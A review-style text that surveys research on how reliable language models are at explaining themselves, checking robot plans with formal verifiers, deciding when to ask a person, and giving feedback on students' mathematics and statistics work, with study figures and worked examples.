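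Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the idea from yes-or-no questions to longer texts. They had GPT-4 Turbo summarise news articles and answer patients' medical questions, explaining each answer. They then changed the inputs in ways that the explanation should still cover, and measured two things:

- precision: the share of the points a reader would expect from the explanation that appear in the new answer
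- generality: 1 minus the average similarity between the changed inputs, so an explanation that covers very different cases scores higher

| Task | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.81–0.89 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Medical suggestions | 0.51–0.59 | 0.20–0.26 |

The ranges cover explanations the model wrote either before or after its answer. For medical questions, more than 40% of the advice a reader would have expected was missing. In a larger test judged by GPT-4 Turbo, medical precision was between 0.46 and 0.66 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B.

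Limpijankit and colleagues doubt that their method suits medicine. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations into separate points, and the explanations fully covered only 52 of the 90 changed questions. A changed answer can also be medically correct. Someone with chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up first, but if they add that they have started taking a caffeine supplement, the right advice is to stop taking it. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the explanations were false, and better evidence that a reader can't use the explanation for one patient to predict the advice for the next.

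Later work on simpler decisions is more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, make yes-or-no predictions about heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer and several non-medical matters. Five other models then guessed each model's answer for a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

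gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five guessers to the wrong answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also found that explanations helped, in a similar comparison that used human readers as well as models.

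The benefit may disappear when a model does something odd. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes did not help other models predict what two Qwen models would do. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Clinicians are most likely to ask for an explanation when the advice looks strange, and this evidence gives them the least reason to trust the explanation in those cases.

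## Checking a robot's plan before it moves

In the simulated kitchen, foresight worked only if the language model correctly predicted the effects of its own steps. A formal verifier is an ordinary program that works out those effects instead, using written rules to simulate and check each step of the plan before the robot moves.

### Replaying a plan

Many verifiers for robot plans read descriptions written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). These descriptions list the objects, the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. The verifier goes through the plan step by step, as SIMMER's executor does, but it tests any safety rules after every action and also checks at the end whether the goal holds.

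Suppose that block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and an arm that can hold one block has to put A on B. The plan "pick up A, stack A on B" fails at the first step, and the verifier reports which step failed and why (C is on top of A). This longer plan passes:

| Step | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lift C off A | Nothing on C, arm empty | Arm holds C, nothing on A |
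| Put C on the table | Arm holds C | Arm empty |
| Pick up A | Nothing on A, arm empty | Arm holds A |
| Stack A on B | Arm holds A, nothing on B | A is on B, as required |

Safety rules can also cover the order of events. For example, a rule that the clamp must close before the dye goes in would have blocked the leak-test plan that ChatGPT approved.

Rules about distance, speed or time need numbers. Signal temporal logic is a notation for such rules, and it gives each plan a score as well as a verdict. For the rule "always stay at least 0.5 m away", the score is the smallest margin at any moment:

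score = minimum over time of (distance − 0.5)

If the robot must stay at least 0.5 m away, distances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 m give margins of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 m. The score is the smallest margin, −0.1, and the verifier rejects the plan because this is below 0. If the last distance were 0.52 m, the plan would pass narrowly, with a score of 0.02. The robot could still come too close between two measurements, so the path needs frequent sampling.

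### Checking while the model is still reasoning

Reasoning models deliberate at length before they answer, and a verifier usually sees only the finished plan. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, checked the plans that models formed along the way. Their system, from October 2026, works as follows:

1. It watches the reasoning for words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm", which often mark a change of direction.
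2. At up to 20 of these points, it pauses the reasoning and has the same model write out, on the side, the plan that its reasoning implies so far.
3. A verifier checks that plan.
4. If the plan is valid, the system stops the model and returns the plan. If the plan breaks no rule but doesn't reach the goal yet, the model carries on. If a step breaks a rule, the system adds the verifier's diagnosis to the reasoning. When the same fault appears at three checks in a row, it tells the model to reconsider its whole approach.

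In the second step, the extracted plans matched a human reading of the reasoning at 87.5% of 128 checkpoints. An extraction mistake can cause a needless correction, but it can't let an invalid plan through, because the system returns the exact plan the verifier approved.

Xu and colleagues tested three DeepSeek-R1 models from early 2025 on 500 problems from five standard planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and running a lift. The table shows the share of problems that ended in a valid plan.

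| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion | Tokens per problem, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% | 1,955 |
| Stop at the first valid plan | 13.0% | 60.0% | 88.6% | 1,920 |
| Check finished plans, up to three rounds | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% | 2,290 |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% | 2,337 |
| SafeInferCom, up to three rounds | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% | 2,119 |

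The largest model sometimes reached a valid plan and then replaced it with an invalid one. This accounted for 27 of its 32 failures in the lift puzzle but only 2 of its 54 failures in the others, so stopping early helped mainly in the lift puzzle. When an intermediate plan broke a rule, the models changed its existing steps by the next checkpoint only about a third of the time. The largest model needed an average of 2.0 more checkpoints to recover with the verifier's diagnosis and 3.9 without it.

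Checking finished plans, which is much simpler, achieved most of the same improvement. For the middle model, it did better than SafeInferCom alone but used about 25% more tokens. Combining the two methods worked best. For the largest model, the combination also took less time on average than the model alone (116 seconds against 132), because stopping early saved more time than the checks added. Token use rose more in a household simulator, where SafeInferCom raised the middle model's success rate from 20% to 59% but its token use went up 3.6 times.

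These figures measure how often plans were valid, not how much harm was prevented. In the five puzzles, an "unsafe" plan is usually one with an unmet precondition, such as lifting a block that has another on top. A robot that ran only approved plans would run no invalid ones under any of the five methods, but with SafeInferCom it would have a plan to run more often.

Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches through the possible actions, solved all 500 problems. Anyone with such a complete description of a task hardly needs a language model to plan it. A language model is more useful when the request doesn't match the description. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) tested household tasks in which the goal and the action rules used different words, such as "hot" and "heated". Fast Downward solved 44% of 134 tasks. Their system, in which a language model translated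 the goal and proposed plans for a verifier to check, solved 97% to 98.5%. A classical planner might have done as well if given the translated goal.

### Training a planner on the verdicts

Rejecting bad plans does not by itself teach a model to write better ones. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, used the verifier to train small models that could run on a robot's own computer. They built problems in which a safety rule excluded the original plan but left another way to reach the goal. For example, the robot might have to tighten one nut before another, or avoid a faulty tool. The models first learned from verified plans and then practised on new problems, with a reward for each attempt:

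| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable plan | −1 |
| A step with an unmet precondition | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| A broken safety rule | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Safe, but short of the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Valid plan | 1 |

Where a failed plan falls in its range depends on its progress:

progress = (*d*₀ − *d*₁) / (*d*₀ + *d*₁)

Here *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the lengths of the shortest plans to the goal from the start and from the point of failure. Suppose the goal was 10 steps away at the start and 6 steps away when the arm reached for a covered block. Progress is then 4/16 = 0.25. Progress can run from −1 to 1, so 0.25 is 62.5% of the way up that range, and the reward is set 62.5% of the way up its own range, at −0.775. The model can therefore learn which of two failed plans was better.

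After training on four kinds of puzzle, models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters wrote valid plans for 70.5%, 74.0% and 76.0% of 200 problems of the same kinds. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 31.0%. All the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the results show that the training helped but are weak evidence of how well the large models would do if they could reason first.

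The choice of training problems strongly affected how often plans broke safety rules. When Xu and colleagues trained the smallest model only on problems without safety rules, 80% of its test plans that reached the goal broke a rule. When every training problem had a rule that changed the plan, only 0.8% did.

Even so, the best model wrote a step with an unmet precondition in 22% of its plans, so the robot would still need the verifier. Up to two rounds of correction raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate only from 74.0% to 77.5%. The verifier's feedback did not fix most of the faults that remained after training.

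### Replanning when the score falls below zero

*T³ Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) uses temporal-logic scores to send plans back for correction. A language model first chooses the places a robot should visit, then assigns a time to each, then writes the program that drives the robot. A check follows each stage, and if the score is below 0, the model sees its failed attempt and tries again.

In flat, simulated worlds with three kinds of navigation task, GPT-4o succeeded 84% to 92% of the time with this method. An older system, in which GPT-4o translated the instruction into temporal logic and a conventional solver found the path, succeeded 50% to 61% of the time. Most of its failures came from mistranslation. The newer system had an advantage because it received rules that people had already checked, while the older one had to write its own. Removing these rules from GPT-4o's instructions sometimes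 made its planning much less reliable. In a game where the robot must collect the right key for each door, planning success fell from 96% to 22%.

### A language model as the judge

A second language model can check plans for which nobody has written formal rules. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) had one model criticise sequences of household actions and another revise them, for up to five rounds. The sequences came from people controlling a simulated robot. They included unnecessary and contradictory steps and omitted necessary ones. Human annotators had marked the errors among 1,408 actions.

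The study reports recall of up to 90% and precision of up to 100%, but no single judge reached both. The ranges below cover each judge's results with four revising models.

| Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62–68% | 98–100% |

GPT o4-mini caught 90% of the errors, but one in five of its alarms was false. DeepSeek-R1 raised almost no false alarms but missed about a third of the errors. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms. A simple program with hand-written rules caught only 22% of the errors in a single pass.

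The judge found nothing more to change in 62% of the sequences after one round and in 96.5% after three, but those plans could still contain errors. Some of the judge's mistakes came from poor state tracking. For example, when a person set the table with two plates, the judge marked the second plate as a needless repeat of the first.

Most of these errors were wasted or forgotten actions, not hazards. An older model was much worse at judging whether plans were formally valid. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which GPT-4 wrote plans for the block puzzle and also judged them. It caught only 7 of 45 invalid plans (16%). When a formal verifier gave the feedback instead, the number of valid plans rose from 40 to 88 out of 100. Newer models are surely better judges, but where a formal description exists, there is little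 reason to use a model instead of the verifier.

### What the verifier cannot see

The main objection to formal verification is that its guarantee covers only what the rules and sensors represent. Without a rule about contamination, for example, a verifier would approve the plan for the contaminated salad. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover omissions from the description, errors in perception or failures of physical execution.

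In a test of *SLoSa* on a desktop arm, the verifier approved 19 of 30 plans from the fully trained model and rejected the other 11, which never ran. The arm completed only 14 of the approved plans. In the other five, it misplaced a block or the stack grew beyond its reach.

The rules may also be wrong, especially when a language model writes them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into PDDL. Its translations were correctly formed 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. A verifier that works from a wrong translation can approve a dangerous plan and make it look safer. These results come from one test of older models, and newer ones may translate better, but a person who knows the task should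 still review the rules.

One reply to the objection is to learn rules from examples of good behaviour, so that engineers don't have to think of them all. For EvoPlan, Nukapotula and colleagues took recordings of people steering robots along pavements and altered them to create bad examples, such as speeding or crowding someone. A search then found rules that separated the original recordings from the altered ones. One rule required a clearance of at least 0.48 m at all times, and another required 0.6 m unless at least three people were nearby.

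The learned rules helped systems that had not been trained on them. A program that blocked rule-breaking moves cut one simulated driver's collisions from 14 to 4 and slightly raised the driver's score. For a simulated walking robot, the share of runs ending in a collision fell from 38.1% to 18.5%, but the success rate also fell by about one percentage point.

The learned rules also had large gaps. The pavement rules flagged only 52% of 1,696 simulated contacts with people, and raised a false alarm in 22% of the periods without contact. Altered recordings about crowd density had made the rules better at detecting crowd-density violations, but nearly all of that improvement disappeared when Nukapotula and colleagues left those recordings out. Even when rules are learned, therefore, somebody still has to think of the kinds of bad behaviour to simulate.

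Another safeguard is to keep checking after the robot starts to move. EvoPlan compares measured distances with the rules during motion and replans when a distance breaks a rule. In four of five simulated factory missions among 9 to 15 pedestrians, the robot had no collisions. In the fifth, a dense group of pedestrians kept the robot from finding an acceptable new route in time. On a real robot, which used a simpler distance check, a new navigation command took about 0.2 seconds and a new plan took about 18 seconds, so a robot that relies on replanning needs something safe to do while it waits.

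Given this objection, anyone who calls an approved plan "safe" should say which rules it passed. But the objection is a weak reason to skip the check, because a verifier with accurate rules blocks every violation of those rules, however often the language model makes them. None of the model judges came close to that.

### Whether checks cost success

A check can also stop a robot or software agent from finishing its task. Dantas and colleagues call this a "verifier tax" and describe it as the most consequential finding in their survey. In the study behind the finding, a verifier blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from one study in a narrow field.

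*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is a poor guide to checking robots' plans. It tested two small models on airline and retail customer service. The same language model proposed and checked the actions, and after three failed attempts the system carried out the last one anyway. Many violations came from invented customer identifiers. The checks increased token use by 2.0 to 2.8 times, which is a real drawback. But a low success rate with a check doesn't show how much the check reduced success, since models this small may complete few tasks safely without one.

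Other evidence suggests that checks can improve task success. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one instead of only blocking it. It raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. *NOMOS* (2026) found that a formally verified check improved success on airline tasks, where a forbidden change to a booking ruins the result anyway. Success on retail tasks tended to be slightly lower with the check, and the transcripts suggest that this was because agents took steps in the wrong sequence. The shop allowed one change per order, so an agent that changed the items first could no longer correct the address, with or without the check.

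Explaining the error and allowing another try therefore seems to matter more than the rejection itself. SafeInferCom does both, and success rose at every model size. Blocking alone leaves the model to find an alternative without feedback, and small models rarely find a good one.

### Deciding when to ask a person

A verifier can't determine what the user meant. If someone asks for "the cup" and there are two on the table, fetching either one may satisfy every rule. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for handling this ambiguity that is now a standard point of comparison. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one.

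As Samani and Atkeson explain, the language model proposes several next actions and scores each for how likely it is to be correct. The developers set a threshold in advance, using example instructions for which they know the right action. The robot keeps every action that reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks the user to choose.

To set the threshold from *n* examples, the developers list the scores that the model gave to the right actions, from highest to lowest, and take the score at position *k*:

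*k* = (*n* + 1) × target success rate, rounded up

Suppose the right actions in nine examples scored 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.77, 0.70, 0.64, 0.55, 0.42 and 0.18. For a target of 80%, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.42. For a target of 90%, *k* is 9 and the threshold drops to the ninth score, 0.18.

| Instruction | Scores of the possible actions | Target of 80% | Target of 90% |
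|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring the blue cup" | Blue cup 0.86, red cup 0.09, plate 0.05 | Act | Act |
| "Bring my cup" | Blue cup 0.70, red cup 0.25, plate 0.05 | Act | Ask |
| "Bring the cup" | Blue cup 0.48, red cup 0.45, plate 0.07 | Ask | Ask |

A stricter target lowers the threshold, so more actions qualify and the robot asks more often. The method still meets the target when the model's scores aren't accurate probabilities, but the robot then asks more questions.

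The guarantee holds only if new instructions resemble the examples used to set the threshold, so a threshold set in one kitchen may fail in another, or after an update to the model. The target is also an average over many instructions. A robot with a 90% target could be right on every easy request and wrong on most of the unusual ones. Errors add up over a procedure, so a target met on single steps may not be met on the whole task, and developers have to set the threshold on complete tasks. The guarantee also depends on the user answering the robot's questions correctly, and the right action for the user's request may still be dangerous.

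Later work has tried to make such decisions during operation. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard (2025), which learns from past runs how often a situation leads to a violation and warns when the risk becomes too high. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead without a false alarm, which could give a person or a backup system time to step in. In household tests, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while agents completed 80.4% of their tasks. In 2026, Kim and colleagues still judged that methods for stepping in when a robot is uncertain were immature, at least for long manipulation tasks.

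### Relying on a model according to its record

KnowNo fixes its threshold before the robot starts work. In a November 2026 review, Samani and Atkeson argue that a system should keep adjusting how much it relies on a language model as evidence about the model builds up. The system could check the model's plans more often, give its predictions less weight, or hand some tasks to another planner.

Whether checking plans is worthwhile depends on how often the planner produces invalid plans and how accurately the checker judges them. In the 2023 test, 45 of the 100 plans were invalid. GPT-4 as judge would have stopped 7 of them and wrongly rejected 1 valid plan. Suppose each check costs $1 and each wrong rejection costs $5. Using the judge is worthwhile only if running an invalid plan costs more than $15 (105 / 7). For a formal verifier that cost the same per check, caught all 45 invalid plans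 and rejected no valid ones, the threshold would be about $2.20 (100 / 45).

The review covers several early systems that adapt in this way. One, by Kiyani and colleagues, uses a stronger verifier's corrections to adjust the thresholds for relying on a weaker model's judgement. On Sudoku puzzles, it was almost as accurate as a system that checked every move, but made fewer checks. Another, by Paudel and colleagues, switches between search strategies, only some of which use a language model, as a robot looks for objects. In simulation, it searched more efficiently than a standard method for learning which option works best.

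How a system uses a language model's knowledge can matter as much as how often it uses it. In simulated household searches, one robot estimated where objects were by combining a model's knowledge of where people store things with the robot's own observations, which cut planning and execution time by 62.7%. A version that let the model update the estimates directly failed in three of five trials.

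If a robot stops checking plans because the last thousand were valid, it will not detect when an update makes the model worse. Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to check a random sample of plans, and estimating reliability again after any change to the model or the machine.

Average reliability is the wrong basis for decisions about rare, severe errors. A model that plans correctly 99.9% of the time could reasonably go unchecked when the robot is sorting laundry. When a mistake could be irreversible, such as pouring the wrong chemical into a tank, the robot should run an independent check every time or wait for a person.

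## Feedback on students' worked solutions

A language model that gives feedback on a student's solution usually has to judge the steps itself, because teachers rarely have written rules covering every valid way to solve a problem. In robotics, a formal verifier can check a plan because somebody has written down what each action requires.

### What correct feedback requires

Suppose three students solve 3(x + 2) = 21, and the teacher's solution is 3x + 6 = 21, 3x = 15, x = 5.

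| Line | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + 2 = 7 | 3x + 2 = 21 | 3x + 6 = 21 |
| 2 | x = 5 | 3x = 19 | 3x = 14 |
| 3 | | x = 19/3 | x = 14/3 |

Student A divided by 3 first, which is valid even though that line isn't in the teacher's solution. Good feedback has to follow the student's own method. Student B made a mistake in line 1, and the other two lines follow correctly from it, so a tutor who objects to line 3 is pointing the student to the wrong line.

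Student C probably made a slip, a careless mistake that the student can correct once someone points it out. Student B may have a misconception, that the 3 multiplies only the first term in the bracket, and would make the same mistake in the next problem. A tutor often can't tell which it is from one solution and may need to set a second problem. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) credits BUGGY, an early program that diagnosed arithmetic errors, with showing that students' mistakes follow systematic patterns. The paper also cites research in which teachers who knew the common misconceptions got better results.

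Researchers who test models on this task need a strict definition of the first error. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) does not count valid alternative methods or correct reasoning from an earlier wrong result as errors. In a physics example from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), the first error is in step 2, where a height of R is misread as 2R, even though a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final answer.

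### GPT-4 as a marker in a statistics course

In January 2024, 70 students at LMU Munich took a 38-task mock exam in introductory statistics and received feedback from the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The exam platform sent the model each task, the instructor's solution, the marking guidelines and the student's answer. For *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (2025), Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch checked all 2,389 pieces of feedback. One of them, who grades the real exam, read everything, and a second rechecked the feedback that the first had flagged. They counted anything that might mislead or confuse a beginner as an error.

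They found at least one error in 167 pieces, or 6.99%. Students had answered correctly in 48.18% of cases and incorrectly in 51.82%, which gives the following rates:

| Student's answer | Pieces of feedback | With an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 1,151 | 30 | 2.6% |
| Incorrect | about 1,238 | 137 | 11.1% |
| All | 2,389 | 167 | 7.0% |

The feedback was therefore about four times as likely to be wrong when the student's answer was wrong, which is when students most need feedback. At these rates, a student who got 8 of 38 answers wrong would receive one or two faulty comments, and a student who got 30 wrong would receive three or four, so an overall error rate measured in a strong class will understate the rate in a weak one.

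The gap may be slightly exaggerated. If the sorting into correct and incorrect answers relied on GPT-4's own marks, right answers that it rejected would count as incorrect. GPT-4 rejected at least ten right answers, but moving them to the correct group would only change the two rates to 3.4% and 10.3%. Task difficulty may also explain part of the gap, because hard tasks could lead both students and the model to make mistakes.

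The ten rejected answers came from a question about how holiday spending rises with household income. The students had correctly written that each additional euro of income goes with an extra 0.3021 euros of spending. GPT-4 told them that this was wrong and that the right figure was 30 cents. It had apparently matched the wording of the instructor's solution, "30 cents", without converting the units.

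The most common error was a failure of state tracking. One task asked for the quartiles of a set of values, the points below which a quarter and three-quarters of them lie. The previous task had introduced a new table, but GPT-4 kept using the old one and gave wrong quartiles to 34 students, almost half of those who received feedback on the task. In another task, GPT-4 mistook a yes-or-no variable for having children for the number of children, which caused 30 more errors.

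These two tasks account for 64 of the 167 errors, while 13 tasks had none. Without these two tasks, the error rate would have been about 4.6%. An instructor who tested a few sample answers per task before the exam would probably have found both faults. The remaining errors were more scattered and would be harder to find this way.

Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily spot, such as the one about cents, from convincing but wrong explanations of a concept. The second kind is a latent failure because the student carries on with a false idea. In an end-of-course survey, 93% of the respondents who had taken the mock exam rated the feedback as rather or very useful, even though it contained an average of 2.4 faulty comments per student.

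GPT-4 is long out of date, but the Munich group has not published a matching error rate for a newer model. *Beyond Correctness* (Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a later mock exam, but measured how much explanation and advice the feedback contained, not how often it was wrong. Some evidence suggests that statistics is an unusually hard subject. In a 2024 experiment reported by KQED, researchers at Berkeley cut ChatGPT's instructional errors to near zero in algebra but only to 13% in statistics. In a later tutoring trial, human reviewers found just five factual errors in 3,617 messages drafted by a Google model, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), although a comment can mislead a student without containing a factual error.

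### Finding the first wrong step

GPT-4 had the instructor's solution in Munich and still made these mistakes. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, measured how much such a solution helps a model find the first wrong step. They used two collections of incorrect solutions:

- VtG has 1,002 attempts at primary-school word problems.
- PRM800K has 2,077 test solutions to harder problems, with an average of about 13 steps.

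Language models wrote the "student" solutions in both, so real students' mistakes may look different.

Srivatsa and colleagues also gave the model the reference solution and had it correct the student's solution with as few changes as possible, keeping the student's method. The model then compared the original with the corrected version to find the first error. The table shows how often models named the right step.

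| Model | Collection | No solution | Reference solution | Corrected student solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | VtG | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | PRM800K | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | VtG | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| Llama3-70B | PRM800K | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | VtG | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | PRM800K | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

Picking a step at random would be right 18.3% of the time on VtG and 9.5% on PRM800K, so "cannot spot" in the title is too strong. But a tutor that matched even the best result on the primary-school problems, 64.8%, would direct about one student in three to the wrong line.

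A corrected version of the student's solution beat the reference solution in 9 of 12 comparisons. A reference solution is hard to use when its method differs from the student's. In one problem about kitchens on a space station, the student took six steps and introduced an unknown *x*, while the reference took three steps without one. The corrected version kept the student's structure, so the missing calculation was easy to see.

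The method worked less well with Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained specifically for mathematics. The model often left the student's first mistake in place and added contradictory steps later to reach the right answer. Only 69.6% of its corrections were right, compared with more than 93% for most of the other models.

Every solution in these tests contained an error, and the models only had to locate it. The tests therefore don't measure how often a model would report an error in a correct solution.

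### Tests with correct solutions and newer models

KMP-Bench, which Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) present in *From Solver to Tutor*, includes correct and incorrect solutions to school problems. The model has to decide whether a solution is correct, name the first wrong step if there is one, and write a correct solution. The first score in the table combines success on correct and incorrect solutions.

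| Model | Finding the first error (F1) | Writing a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.5 | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.3 | 90.9% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 74.6 | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 73.5 | 81.0% |

All the models scored higher on writing a solution than on finding the error, although the two scores measure different things. These results are better than those on VtG, but the student errors are again synthetic. Gemini 2.0 Flash also generated most of the test material, which may have helped it come first.

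Students can also reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, for example by crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash caught 83.6% of the correct answers that rested on a misconception and accepted 94.0% of the sound explanations. A larger thinking budget slightly lowered its overall accuracy, apparently because the model marked more correct work as flawed.

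These rates are good, but few right answers rest on a misconception. If 50 of 1,000 did, Gemini would catch about 42 of them and also flag about 57 sound explanations, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. A tutor could respond to a flag by asking the student to explain the step, which would do little harm if the reasoning was sound.

Other results for newer models conflict. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 accepted 97.1% of correct solutions to primary-school problems but located the first error in only 4.8% of the faulty ones. Much older models did far better on similar problems, so the set-up may have led GPT-5 to accept nearly everything. Some researchers already rely on stronger models to find first errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, for instance,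 used Claude Opus 5.5.

Identifying the cause of a mistake is harder than detecting the mistake. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), small open models had to choose which of 55 misconceptions had caused a mistake. The best, Qwen3.5-9B, was right 54.5% of the time. Mistral-7B was the best at detecting mistakes but the worst at identifying their causes, with at most 25.5% correct.

Models also tend to diagnose misconceptions that students do not have. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), several models diagnosed students' difficulties in tutoring conversations. When a conversation did not support any diagnosis, the models still attributed the difficulty to a gap in the student's understanding 35% of the time. They shared this bias, so a vote among them would not remove it. A student who made a slip might then have to sit through an explanation of something they already understand.

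### Why a good solver can misjudge a student

Judging a student's attempt requires a model to follow the student's reasoning, including the parts that make no sense, while solving the problem requires only one route to the answer. Srivatsa and colleagues found that whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it found the student's error. The similarity between the reference solution and the student's work mattered much more. When students had misunderstood the question, models tended to place the error well after it occurred, perhaps because the steps that follow a misreading can each look reasonable.

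University proofs make this difficulty especially clear, because one statement can have several very different proofs. Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, built a feedback system that Imperial College London has put on its homework platform. One of their test questions asked for a proof that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. The student's solution ran as follows:

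1. There are infinitely many primes, and every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 on division by 6.
2. At least one of these two groups must therefore be infinite.
3. If it is the first group, add 5 to each prime in it. If it is the second, add 7. Every sum is a multiple of 6.

The student's proof is correct and needs no advanced theory. GPT-4.1 rejected it, claiming "significant logical gaps", and suggested adding 3 to primes of the form 6*n* − 3. But every such number is divisible by 3, so the only prime among them is 3 itself. This mistake was already in the marking scheme GPT-4.1 had written before judging the student's work. The older reasoning model o4-mini had prepared for a proof that used an advanced theorem, but it still recognised the student's simpler proof as valid, as did GPT-5.

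Gohr and colleagues wrote five such questions to stress-test the system. GPT-4.1 failed on all five, while o4-mini and GPT-5 each gave good feedback on two. GPT-5 did very well on four when the system had it analyse the student's answer carefully before writing feedback. Five questions are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result fits the finding that a correction in the student's own style helps.

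On 65 solutions to ordinary first-year problems, the system did about as well as human graders. Two graders gave the same mark, from 0 to 5, to only 32.3% of the solutions, and their marks had a correlation of 0.49 (the maximum is 1). Gohr and colleagues had other models infer a mark from the system's written feedback. The best version's inferred marks had a correlation of at least 0.57 with the agreed human marks. This comparison favours the system somewhat, because the agreed marks are more reliable than either grader's alone and Gohr and colleagues had used 32 of the questions to develop the prompts.

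The low agreement between graders also limits what any such test can show. Graders may agree that a step is missing but disagree about how serious that is. A related problem was that the system raised unjustified objections to the teachers' own model solutions, mostly because it didn't know which earlier results the course allowed students to use. An instructor can supply that information.

### Whether learners notice

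Faulty feedback does less harm if the student recognises it. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2025), Tiffany Li and collaborators tested whether learners notice errors, using an introductory statistics chatbot with planted factual errors. The 177 college students and adult learners could check its answers with an online textbook and a search engine, and could earn a small bonus for reporting problems. Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

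Participants who encountered the chatbot's errors answered 25% to 30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% for those who did not. Some participants checked the chatbot only when it contradicted what they already believed, which doesn't help a beginner. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more errors. The physicians who followed flawed diagnostic advice had the training to question it, but students often ask for help because they lack that kind of knowledge.

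An earlier experiment distinguished between two kinds of marking error. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied students in a programming course who explained in plain English what a piece of code does. A simple statistical program, not a language model, marked their answers, and the researchers set some of the marks in advance so that students would encounter more marking errors. All the students also saw examples of correct answers. Later, they answered a slightly changed version of each question. Some students took part in an interview and others in an online survey, which was closer to ordinary homework. The table shows the estimated chance of answering the later question correctly.

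| First answer and its mark | Interview | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, marked wrong | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Wrong, marked right | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| Right, marked right | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| Right, marked wrong | 61.7% | 36.3% |

When the program marked a wrong answer as right, students in the survey recognised their mistake only about 20% of the time, compared with 75% when it marked the wrong answer as wrong. Many skipped the model answers once they saw they had passed. Others read them and still decided their own answer was close enough. Stronger students were slightly less likely to notice their mistakes, perhaps because they were more confident.

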